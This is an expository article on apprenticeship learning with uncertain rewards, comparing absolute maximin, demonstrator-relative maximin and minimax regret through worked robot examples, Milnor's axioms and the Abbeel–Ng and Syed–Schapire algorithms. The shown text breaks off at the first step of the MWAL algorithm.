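# Maximin and Minimax Regret in Apprenticeship Learning with Uncertain Rewards

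## Learning from demonstrations when the reward stays uncertain

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the apprentice, learns a task by watching another, the demonstrator, perform it. Most methods for training an agent start from a reward function, which gives a number to every situation the agent can be in, and look for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Apprenticeship learning suits tasks where nobody can confidently write that function down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed against following distance, lane position and distance from pedestrians, and although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could state the right weights.

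Demonstrations help narrow down the reward function but rarely identify it, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The apprentice is usually left with a set of candidates, the reward set, and must still choose how to act. A cautious apprentice could use absolute maximin, choosing the behaviour whose lowest score over the reward set is highest. It could instead use demonstrator-relative maximin, choosing the behaviour with the highest worst-case margin over the demonstrator. Or it could use minimax regret, choosing the behaviour whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable score under the same reward. These criteria often lead to different choices because of what a reward function is and how little behaviour reveals about it.

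### A decision process without a reward

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, and whether it still has the parcel), a set of actions (a move in one of four directions) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. A wheel may slip, so the robot does not always end up where it tried to go. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The model also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward function. Abbeel and Ng leave out the reward function, so their apprentice knows how likely each outcome of an action is but not which outcomes are better.

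A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards arrive at different times, and the discount factor puts them on one scale: a reward that arrives after t steps counts for γ^t times its face value. In a worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps but only 0.84 after 17. The return of a policy under a reward function r is the expected discounted sum

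$$V(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t)\right],$$

where s_t is the state at step t and the expectation averages over starting states, wheel slips and any randomness in the policy itself.

Abbeel and Ng add an assumption that makes the mathematics much easier. They take the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w lists their weights. The return then splits in two:

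$$V(\pi, r) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\right].$$

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature totals, usually called feature expectations. These totals depend only on what the robot does, and what people care about determines the weights.

The robot's reward depends on two features. Delivery is 1 when the parcel arrives, and wet floor is 1 on every freshly mopped tile. The direct route delivers after 15 steps and crosses wet tiles at steps 3 and 4. With γ = 0.99, its discounted totals are 0.86 for delivery and about 1.93 for wet floor. A dry detour takes 17 steps, with totals of 0.84 and 0. If delivery has weight 1, the detour has the higher return when the penalty for each wet tile is more than about 0.009.

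The robot can also toss a coin before it sets off, then follow the direct route on heads and the detour on tails. The mixture's feature totals are the average of the two routes' totals. Mixing can be a useful hedge when the reward is unknown, but it gains nothing when the reward is known, because one of the two routes is then at least as good as the mixture.

The apprentice can also use feature totals to learn without identifying the reward. It can estimate the demonstrator's totals by averaging over observed runs, and then find a policy with nearly the same totals. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the two vectors of totals are within ε of each other, the two returns differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length 1 or less. Their result does not require the demonstrator to be optimal, only to be trying to do well. But as Syed and Schapire (2007) pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach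 to Apprenticeship Learning*, the guarantee also limits how much better the apprentice can do, so it will do almost as badly as a poor demonstrator. To do better, the apprentice has to reason about which rewards are possible.

### Why behaviour does not identify the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is always large. It includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all actions optimal in all states, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. In a task that never ends, every constant reward has the same effect, so a robot that spins in the corridor earns as much as one that delivers.

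Less trivial rewards are ambiguous too. If the demonstrator takes the dry detour because it is the better route, then the penalty for a wet tile is at least about 0.009, but the choice doesn't show whether it is 0.01 or 10. Demonstrations also don't reveal the reward's scale, because multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number and doesn't change which policies are best.

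Adding a constant c to the reward at every step of a task that never ends raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c when γ is 0.99. The order of the policies stays the same, so no amount of optimal behaviour can reveal a reward offset, which is an amount that one candidate reward adds equally to the return of every policy.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change which policies are optimal when episodes can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward per step is changed to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. The agent collects nothing after the episode ends, so longer runs collect the constant more times. The problem disappears if all runs from a given state have the same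 length, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to a fixed length.

Reward offsets can also occur in tasks that end. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that cannot be detected from various kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that equals zero once an episode is over. For the robot, this could be a bonus for getting closer to the door, which it loses when it moves away. Over a whole run the terms cancel in pairs, even if the episode ends early, leaving only −Φ(s₀), a reward offset that depends on the starting state and not on the policy.

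Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity about the reward does no harm when every reward compatible with the demonstrations leads to the same outcome in the application at hand. An apprentice can copy an optimal demonstrator if it will work in the same building and has seen what the demonstrator does everywhere it will have to work. The ambiguity can cause problems if the demonstrator made mistakes, the demonstrations left out parts of the building, or the apprentice moves to another building.

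### Where reward sets come from

The simplest way to define the reward set is to make an assumption about the weights. Syed and Schapire require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1, so the set contains every way of dividing one unit of importance among the features. The designer must then code each feature so that more of it is better, for example "dry floor" instead of "wet floor". This is easy when the signs are obvious, but if the designer gets a sign wrong, the true reward may lie outside the set, in which case the worst case over the set doesn't account for it.

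Observed behaviour constrains the reward in a different way. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible reward set as all rewards between −1 and 1 under which no action, in any state and at any step, improves on the demonstrator's policy. This definition assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop that assumption. For each demonstrator, they take an upper bound on how far it falls short of optimal and keep the rewards that respect the bound. They then intersect the resulting sets across demonstrators, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it.

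Kim and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the other 19. They picked the reward in the intersection that put the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy, and measured how suboptimal the truly optimal behaviour was under it. The average error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that fits a single reward to the pooled demonstrations, it fell only slightly, from 0.564 to 0.550. Many poor demonstrators can therefore narrow the reward set considerably if the bounds on their errors are sound, but Kim and colleagues concede that such bounds may be unavailable in practice. They also normalise rewards to sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward but still leaves a constant reward in the set.

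A person can also answer questions about the reward. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) start with upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state, then ask whether a particular reward is at least some number b. A yes raises the lower bound to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b.

The last common source is a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) represents it by a finite list of sampled reward functions. An apprentice can treat the list as a reward set and guard against its worst member, but this ignores the probabilities, and adding samples can never improve the worst case. The paper instead uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction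 of cases. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the probabilities in the goal, which is to find a policy that comes within ε of the best achievable return with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

### The three criteria in one notation

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the reward set and π_E the demonstrator's policy. Absolute maximin chooses the policy that attains

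$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; V(\pi, r).$$

It uses no comparison at all. Demonstrator-relative maximin, the objective of Syed and Schapire, subtracts the return of one fixed policy before it takes the worst case:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \bigl[ V(\pi, r) - V(\pi_E, r) \bigr].$$

Minimax regret compares the chosen policy with the best policy for each reward, and that best policy can be a different one every time the reward changes:

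$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \Bigl[ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r) \Bigr].$$

With linear rewards, V(π, r) becomes w · μ(π) throughout. When there is no demonstrator to watch, Syed and Schapire set the demonstrator's feature totals to zero, which turns the second criterion into the first.

Regan and Boutilier trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They describe it as a game in which an adversary sees the apprentice's policy and then picks both a reward and a rival policy to maximize the loss. If the chosen policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) apply the same definition to a finite set of decision processes that can differ in transition probabilities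 as well as rewards.

An offset in the reward appears in both terms of a margin or a regret and cancels, but in absolute maximin it remains and can decide which candidate reward counts as the worst case. Scale doesn't cancel in any of these criteria. Doubling a candidate reward doubles its margins and regrets, which gives that candidate more influence on the worst case, so the choice of bounds on the reward set matters. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that without any bounds, every policy can have infinite worst-case regret.

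Including the zero reward in the set does not affect minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret under it. In demonstrator-relative maximin, however, every policy has a margin of zero under the zero reward, so no policy can have a worst-case margin above zero, and copying the demonstrator is already a solution. Syed and Schapire exclude the zero reward by requiring the weights to sum to 1.

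The second and third criteria coincide when the demonstrator is optimal under every reward in the set. Its return is then the best achievable under each reward, so the margin is the negative of the regret, and copying the demonstrator solves both problems with zero regret. The criteria can differ only when the demonstrator is suboptimal under some candidate reward, which is when an apprentice can gain by not copying.

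The word "regret" has other uses in this literature. In online learning it usually means the shortfall from the best policy, summed over all the episodes in which an agent is still learning. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, also sum over episodes but measure the shortfall from the demonstrator, under whichever cost function makes the total largest. Their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from an error term due to limited demonstrations. This kind of regret describes how fast the algorithm learns, whereas minimax regret concerns a single policy that the apprentice has already settled on. Brown and colleagues use "baseline regret" for the shortfall from the demonstrator, which is the demonstrator-relative margin with its sign reversed.

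## Three criteria applied to one small table

Suppose the parcel robot has three policies and its reward set contains only r₁ and r₂. Under r₁, fast delivery matters most. Under r₂, the robot should keep out of a workshop where people are busy. The policy Stay keeps the robot at its dock, and Shortcut sends it through the workshop. The demonstrator took the shortcut on half of its runs and stayed at the dock on the others, so its average return under each reward is halfway between those of Stay and Shortcut.

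| Policy | Return under r₁ | Return under r₂ | Lowest return | Largest regret | Lowest margin over the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 2 | **2** | 8 | −4 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 0 | **2** | −1 |
| Demonstrator | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **0** |

Absolute maximin picks Stay, because its return is never below 2. Minimax regret picks Shortcut. The best available returns are 10 under r₁ and 2 under r₂, so Shortcut is never more than 2 below the best, while Stay is 8 below it under r₁. Demonstrator-relative maximin picks Demonstrator, because Stay returns 4 less than Demonstrator under r₁ and Shortcut returns 1 less under r₂.

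Decision theorists first used such tables for uncertainty about facts, with one column for each possible state of the world. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) proposed minimax regret for software that makes recommendations to a user whose preferences are only partly known. In that setting, each column is a utility function the user might have, just as each column here is a reward the demonstrator might have had.

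The robot can also randomize. If it takes the shortcut with probability p and otherwise stays, its returns are 2 + 8p under r₁ and 2 − 2p under r₂, and its regrets are 8 − 8p and 2p. The maximum regret is smallest when the two regrets are equal, at p = 0.8. It is then 1.6, lower than for any single policy. Randomizing doesn't help under absolute maximin, because the return under r₂ drops below 2 whenever p is above zero. It doesn't help under demonstrator-relative maximin either, because the margins over the demonstrator are 8p − 4 and 1 − 2p, and one of them is negative unless p = 0.5, which reproduces the demonstrator's returns.

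### Shifting and rescaling one reward

Adding 5 to every return under r₂ changes the rows to Stay (2, 7), Shortcut (10, 5) and Demonstrator (6, 6), and absolute maximin switches from Stay to Demonstrator. The regrets and margins don't change, so the other two criteria pick the same policies as before.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in energy planning. Suppose a planner must decide how much electricity generation to build, and in one scenario the country also converts its home heating to hydrogen. The hydrogen network costs the same whatever the planner decides, but it can make that scenario the most expensive. A planner who minimizes the worst-case cost would then choose the generation capacity that suits the hydrogen scenario, even if the choice makes almost no difference in that scenario and a large difference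 in the others.

An energy planner could at least reply that the hydrogen bill is real money, but an apprentice often can't claim that a reward offset is real, because demonstrations may not reveal it.

Multiplying a column, by contrast, can change which policy is chosen. If the original returns under r₂ are ten times as large, the rows are Stay (2, 20), Shortcut (10, 0) and Demonstrator (6, 10). The largest regrets are now 8, 20 and 10, so minimax regret among unmixed policies switches to Stay. With randomization the change is less abrupt, and the best probability of Shortcut falls from 80% to about 29%. Absolute maximin also changes its choice, to Demonstrator.

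Demonstrator-relative maximin makes the same choice after rescaling, because every alternative has a negative margin under at least one reward, and multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative margin positive. But if the apprentice can beat the demonstrator under every reward, the scale of each reward affects which improvement it picks.

Minimax regret therefore doesn't require comparing levels across rewards, but it still requires a common unit. In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) consider the case where every possible payoff in some states is lower than every possible payoff in the others. They found that the usual axioms then no longer uniquely justify maximin, because a rule that ignores the bad states also satisfies them. Minimax regret loses its unique justification too, even though it only uses payoff differences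 within a state.

### Adding a policy that the apprentice does not choose

Suppose the robot in the original table has a fourth policy, Guard, which is to block the workshop door all day. Guard returns −20 under r₁ and 10 under r₂. The best return under r₂ rises from 2 to 10, so the largest regrets become 8 for Stay, 10 for Shortcut, 9 for Demonstrator and 30 for Guard. The minimax regret choice among unmixed policies changes from Shortcut to Stay, even though Guard itself has by far the largest regret. Stay is still the absolute maximin choice, and Demonstrator is still the demonstrator-relative maximin choice.

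Guard changes the choice because the best return is now 10 under both rewards. Each regret is therefore 10 minus the return, so minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the lowest return, and minimax regret and absolute maximin must lead to the same choice.

Randomization complicates this example. A mixture of 75% Shortcut and 25% Guard returns 2.5 under both rewards, which is better than Stay, so an apprentice that can randomize would use Guard. The problem remains, however, if Guard returns only 4 under r₂. Adding Guard then changes the mixture with the smallest maximum regret from 80% Shortcut and 20% Stay to 60% Shortcut and 40% Stay, even though Guard itself gets no probability.

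The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in the 1950s. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, compares the behaviour to that of a customer who learns that the butcher has goose and so asks for duck instead of chicken. Savage granted that such a rule can't be selecting the best act, but replied that nobody had said it did. He regarded minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases in which "best" has no workable meaning. He also thought the behaviour was less strange in a group, since a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available.

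Anderson and Zachary are more concerned about this, because someone may choose the options strategically. When a planner picks among projects that firms have proposed, a firm could submit a project that has no chance of winning in order to change which of the others wins. They also note that pairwise comparisons by maximum regret can form a cycle. For example, suppose three policies have returns (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) under three rewards. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each time with a maximum regret of 2 against 3.

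An added policy can have this effect only if it beats every existing policy under some reward. Otherwise the best return in each column stays the same, and so do the existing policies' regrets. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker independence axiom, which covers only added options that are never strictly the best, to characterize a form of minimax regret whose choices stay consistent over time. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the stronger axiom in someone's choices as evidence that they perceive ambiguity. Because minimax regret can depend on options that a designer adds or forgets, the designer should define the apprentice's available policies by what the robot can physically do.

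### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor studied these rules in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954. He listed conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy and asked which rules satisfy each one. Puppe and Schlag restate the conditions. Some are hard to object to, namely that the rule should rank all the policies and that a policy that does strictly better than another under every reward should rank higher. Symmetry means that the names of the rows and columns make no difference. Column duplication means that listing the same column twice makes no difference. Convexity means that if two policies are equally good, an even mixture of them is at least as good as either.

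Two more conditions separate absolute maximin from minimax regret. Column linearity requires the ranking to stay the same when a constant is added to one column. Row adjunction requires the ranking of the existing rows to stay the same when a new row is added. Of these two conditions, maximin satisfies only row adjunction, and minimax regret satisfies only column linearity. Milnor showed that, given the other conditions and continuity, maximin is the only rule that satisfies row adjunction. Minimax regret is the only one that satisfies column linearity and a weaker form of row adjunction, which applies only when the new row is not uniquely the best in any column.

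The proof for minimax regret uses the same mechanism as the Guard example. Column linearity lets us add a constant to each column so that every column has the same highest entry. Regret is then a constant minus the return, and the rest of the proof is the same as for maximin.

Two other rules help show what these conditions exclude. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. If the best outcome has weight α, Stay scores 2 and Shortcut scores 10α, so Shortcut wins when α is above 0.2. The rule is less pessimistic than maximin but just as sensitive to offsets. For example, with α = 0.1 it picks Stay in the original table but Demonstrator after 5 is added to r₂.

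Equal-weight Bayesian choice, which goes back to Laplace, treats every column as equally likely and picks the row with the highest sum. In the original table the sums are 4, 10 and 7, so it picks Shortcut. It satisfies both column linearity and row adjunction, and the lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (TU Delft, 2010) recommend it for this kind of reason. But it fails column duplication. If a designer lists r₂ five times, the sums become 12 for Stay, 10 for Shortcut and 11 for Demonstrator, so the choice changes to Stay. This is a serious weakness when there is no natural way to count the candidate rewards. It is less of a problem if the list is a sample from a posterior, because the repetitions then carry information about probability.

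| Rule | Unaffected by a constant added to one column | Unaffected by an unused new policy | Unaffected by a duplicated column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute maximin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurwicz | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demonstrator-relative maximin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Pessimism and ignored evidence

Abraham Wald, who introduced maximin into statistics, said little in its favour. According to Savage, he gave no motivation for the rule and remarked only that it might appeal to some people. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that Wald considered it a reasonable solution when the decision maker has no prior distribution. The distinction between maximin and minimax regret also mattered less to Wald than it does here, because he thought that in typical problems the best achievable income is zero in every state.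 In such problems regret is the negative of income, so the two rules agree.

Savage thought Wald's version was untenable outside such problems. His main example is a person with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 whether or not it was sound. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the person should throw it away, which is reasonable without further information. But suppose a free test is available that gives the wrong verdict one time in twenty. If the ladder is defective, following the test has an expected return of −1.45, worse than the −1 from always throwing the ladder away. A person using maximin would therefore throw the ladder away whatever the test showed, and would do the same with any better test that still had some chance of passing a defective ladder.

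The minimax regret policy does use the test. If the ladder is defective, the best achievable return is −1, so following the test has a regret of 0.45. If the ladder is sound, the regret is 0.1. Without a test, the best randomized choice has a maximum regret of about 1.64.

Savage also discusses a forecasting problem from Hodges and Lehmann, in which the reason for ignoring the data is easy to isolate. After n tosses of a coin with unknown chance p of heads, a person names a number q and pays (1 − q)² if the next toss is heads and q² if it is tails. The expected payment is

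$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The person cannot control p(1 − p), a column shift that is largest when the coin is fair. A person using maximin therefore plans for the fair coin and always answers one half, even after a long run of heads. Regret excludes the shift, leaving (q − p)². The rule that minimizes maximum expected regret uses the tosses. After 100 tosses, its maximum expected regret is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for always answering one half.

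Whether this criticism applies to an apprentice depends on how it uses the demonstrations. *Econometrics For Decision Making* distinguishes between information that rules out some states and sample data that are informative but leave every state possible. If demonstrations remove rewards from the set, absolute maximin will respond to them because it takes the worst case over a smaller set. If the demonstrator is noisy and no observation rules out any reward, a maximin apprentice may behave as if it had seen no demonstrations.

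Some numerical evidence also suggests that maximin is too cautious on average. Anderson and Zachary drew random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with every cost uniform between 0 and 1. Maximin, which here means choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost, gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. A planner who knows that the scenarios are equally likely and minimizes the average cost gets 0.325, the best possible figure. Minimax regret therefore closes most of the gap between maximin and the best possible figure, although the gap is small. The gap would be larger if the scenarios had different cost levels. Adding 1 to every cost in one scenario makes maximin's choice depend on that scenario alone. Excluding the added 1, maximin's average cost rises to 0.375, while minimax regret's stays at 0.329.

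Maximin is defensible when the level of the outcome matters and the zero point is meaningful. TU Delft suggests it for people in charge of health, security or safety. If a return below 1 means that the robot injures someone under either reward, it matters little that Shortcut is only 2 short of the best under r₂. Minimax regret does not guard against such outcomes, since it can accept a terrible one whenever the alternatives are nearly as terrible.

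Savage thought minimax regret was attractive only when its maximum regret is small compared with what serious alternatives might lose. If someone then claimed to know of a better act, the decision maker could answer that the chosen act can lose only a little, while the other could lose much more. Easily obtained observations help because they often make the smallest achievable maximum regret low. When it is not low, the rule can give silly recommendations. For example, a person following minimax regret who was offered an even bet that car engines would become obsolete by 1970 would toss a coin to decide whether to accept. Savage thought most people would happily bet against obsolescence. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the statistical devices he considered ill-founded.

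A version of this objection also applies to the forecasting problem. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax regret forecast beats the plain proportion of heads by about 0.6% if the coin is exactly fair, but it does worse once the chance of heads is more than about 0.04 away from one half. Few people would choose the minimax regret forecast unless they already believed the coin was almost fair. Savage accepted this as a valid objection to the rule.

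Anderson and Zachary show more generally that when the decision is a point in an n-dimensional space, at most n + 1 scenarios are enough to determine the solution, under both maximin and minimax regret. For an apprentice with linear rewards, the decision is a vector of feature totals, so with five features, at most six candidate rewards determine the choice. Someone who avoids probabilities this way therefore still has to judge which extreme rewards belong in the set.

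### A fixed demonstrator as the reference point

Each worst-case criterion in the table subtracts a reference value from each column before taking the lowest entry. Absolute maximin subtracts (0, 0), demonstrator-relative maximin subtracts the demonstrator's returns (6, 1), and minimax regret subtracts the best returns (10, 2). Gulko and Leung (2015) propose a similar unified treatment in *Maximin Safety*, using what they call anchoring functions. Their own rule subtracts the worst return in each column, here (2, 0), and selects Demonstrator. In their example with four acts, maximin, minimax regret, their rule and a purely optimistic rule each select a different act. Robot planners have also used a single state as the reference point.

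The demonstrator-relative criterion has both of Milnor's contested properties. Adding a constant to a column doesn't affect the scores, because the constant cancels when the demonstrator's return is subtracted, as it does in regret. Adding a policy doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones, because each policy's score depends only on its own returns and the demonstrator's. Minimax regret lacks this second property because it measures each policy against the best available return in each column, which a new policy can raise.

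A new policy can still beat the demonstrator under both rewards. With Guard available, a mixture of 87.5% Shortcut and 12.5% Guard returns 6.25 under r₁ and 1.25 under r₂, which is 0.25 more than the demonstrator in each case. An apprentice that can randomize should prefer this mixture.

The criterion no longer treats the policies symmetrically, because the demonstrator's row has a special role. In the original table, it picks whichever policy the demonstrator follows. It would pick Shortcut if the demonstrator had always taken the shortcut, and Stay if the demonstrator had always stayed at the dock. This happens because none of the three policies or their mixtures is at least as good as a different one under both rewards, so any departure from the demonstrator's policy does worse under at least one reward. Favoring the demonstrator's policy is sensible if the demonstrator's choice is evidence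 about the right trade-off, but arbitrary if it is just habit.

### When the demonstrator is optimal or nearly optimal

The choice between minimax regret and demonstrator-relative maximin matters less as the demonstrator gets better. Write V*(r) for the best achievable return under r, and define two quantities for each policy, its maximum regret M and its worst shortfall against the demonstrator G:

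$$M(\pi)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\bigl[V^*(r)-V(\pi,r)\bigr],\qquad G(\pi)=\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\bigl[V(\pi_E,r)-V(\pi,r)\bigr].$$

Minimax regret minimizes M. Demonstrator-relative maximin minimizes G, because the worst shortfall is the lowest margin with its sign reversed.

If the demonstrator is optimal under every reward in the set, then V(π_E, r) = V*(r) for every r, so M and G are identical and copying the demonstrator solves both problems. Any other solution must also have zero regret, and so be optimal, under every reward.

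Copying the demonstrator also solves absolute maximin in this case, since no policy has a higher return than the demonstrator under any reward. But absolute maximin may have other solutions that are much worse. If the demonstrator's returns are (10, 2), a policy with returns (2, 2) has the same lowest return but a regret of 8 under the first reward.

Now suppose that the demonstrator is suboptimal, but never by more than d. Regret splits into the demonstrator's own regret and the policy's shortfall against the demonstrator:

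$$V^*(r)-V(\pi,r)=\underbrace{\bigl[V^*(r)-V(\pi_E,r)\bigr]}_{\text{between }0\text{ and }d}+\bigl[V(\pi_E,r)-V(\pi,r)\bigr].$$

Taking the maximum over r gives

$$G(\pi)\;\le\;M(\pi)\;\le\;G(\pi)+d.$$

A policy's maximum regret is thus at least its worst shortfall against the demonstrator and at most that shortfall plus d. In the original table, the demonstrator is 4 short of the best under r₁ and 1 short under r₂, so d is 4. Stay has a worst shortfall of 4 and a maximum regret of 8, which is its upper limit. Shortcut has a worst shortfall of 1 and a maximum regret of 2, which is below its upper limit of 5.

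The bound also limits what an apprentice can lose by using the demonstrator-relative criterion when it really cares about regret. Let π_G minimize G and π_M minimize M. Then

$$M(\pi_G)\le G(\pi_G)+d\le G(\pi_M)+d\le M(\pi_M)+d.$$

So the policy's maximum regret is within d of the smallest possible. It is also at most d, because copying the demonstrator has a worst shortfall of zero and π_G's worst shortfall is no larger. This is useful when the demonstrator is near-optimal, a common assumption in deep imitation learning. The reward sets of Kim and colleagues come with bounds of the required kind. However, d must be in the same units as the rewards and must hold under every reward in the set, including ones the demonstrator never had in mind.

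The criteria can agree even when d is large. If the demonstrator falls short by at least c and at most d, the same argument replaces d with d − c in the comparison between π_G and π_M. The difference between the criteria therefore comes from how much the demonstrator's suboptimality varies across rewards. Suppose a demonstrator has returns (8, 0), which is 2 short of the best under both rewards. Demonstrator-relative maximin then picks 80% Shortcut and 20% Stay, the same mixture that minimizes maximum regret, and beats the demonstrator by at least 0.4 under either reward.

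## A driving simulator: the worst-case margin over the demonstrator

Under Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, an apprentice inherits the demonstrator's faults. Syed and Schapire introduced demonstrator-relative maximin three years later to prevent this. They kept Abbeel and Ng's setting, including a simulated highway, but had the apprentice maximize its worst-case margin over the demonstrator under rewards whose signs the designer knows.

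### Copying the demonstrator's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng's projection method keeps a mixture of policies and moves its feature totals towards the demonstrator's totals, μ_E. In each round it subtracts the mixture's totals from μ_E and uses the difference as the feature weights, which rewards whatever the mixture has too little of. It finds the best policy for that reward, then blends this policy into the mixture in the proportion that brings the totals closest to μ_E. It stops when the distance is at most ε. With k features, this takes at most on the order of

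$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

rounds.

Abbeel and Ng tested their approach on five driving styles. The car always drove at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the researchers demonstrated each style for two minutes. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" style aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The apprentice reproduced all five. The nasty demonstrator spent 11.7% of the driving time in collision and its apprentice 13.3%, while the nice demonstrator and its apprentice had almost no collisions.

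This is a success if the aim is to learn a style, but a fault if the aim is to drive well and the demonstrator is careless, because an apprentice that matches totals can't distinguish the demonstrator's preferences from mistakes.

Feature matching is itself a form of demonstrator-relative maximin. Suppose the weights can be any vector w of length at most 1. The worst weights for a policy point in exactly the opposite direction to its difference from the demonstrator, so

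$$\min_{\|w\|_2\le 1} w\cdot\bigl(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\bigr) = -\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 .$$

Abbeel and Ng's reward set contains the opposite of every reward in it, so any departure from the demonstrator's totals is a loss under some reward. Maximizing the worst margin therefore means minimizing the distance to those totals, a connection Shani and colleagues also draw. Syed and Schapire changed the reward set.

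### A game with nonnegative weights

In Syed and Schapire's game, the features take values between −1 and 1, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The apprentice chooses a mixed policy ψ, which picks one deterministic policy at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout. An imaginary adversary then chooses the weights. The apprentice's best worst-case margin is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\min_{w}\;\bigl[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\bigr].$$

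This is a zero-sum game, since the adversary loses whatever the apprentice gains, and v* is its value. The margin is a weighted average of the apprentice's gains over the demonstrator on each feature, so the adversary can minimize it by putting all the weight on the feature with the smallest gain. The apprentice therefore maximizes its smallest gain across the features.

The value is never negative. This would be obvious if the apprentice could simply play the demonstrator's policy, which has a margin of zero under all weights. But a demonstrator may randomize at every step, whereas the apprentice in this game only mixes deterministic policies. Syed and Schapire get round this with von Neumann's minimax theorem, which allows the two players to move in the other order without changing the value:

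$$v^* = \min_{w}\max_{\psi}\;\bigl[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\bigr].$$

The weights w are now chosen before the policy. Once they are fixed, the reward is known, and every Markov decision process with a known reward has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, so the inner maximum is at least zero for every w, and therefore so is its minimum over w.

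The value is positive exactly when some mixture has a higher total than the demonstrator on every feature. If the demonstrator has the highest achievable total on even one feature, the value is zero.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A linear program can solve a small zero-sum game directly, but here the game matrix has a column for every deterministic policy. A robot with 100 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10⁶⁰. Syed and Schapire therefore adapted an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Schapire that never writes the matrix out. They call the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It works as follows:

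1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrator's runs and give all k features the same weight.
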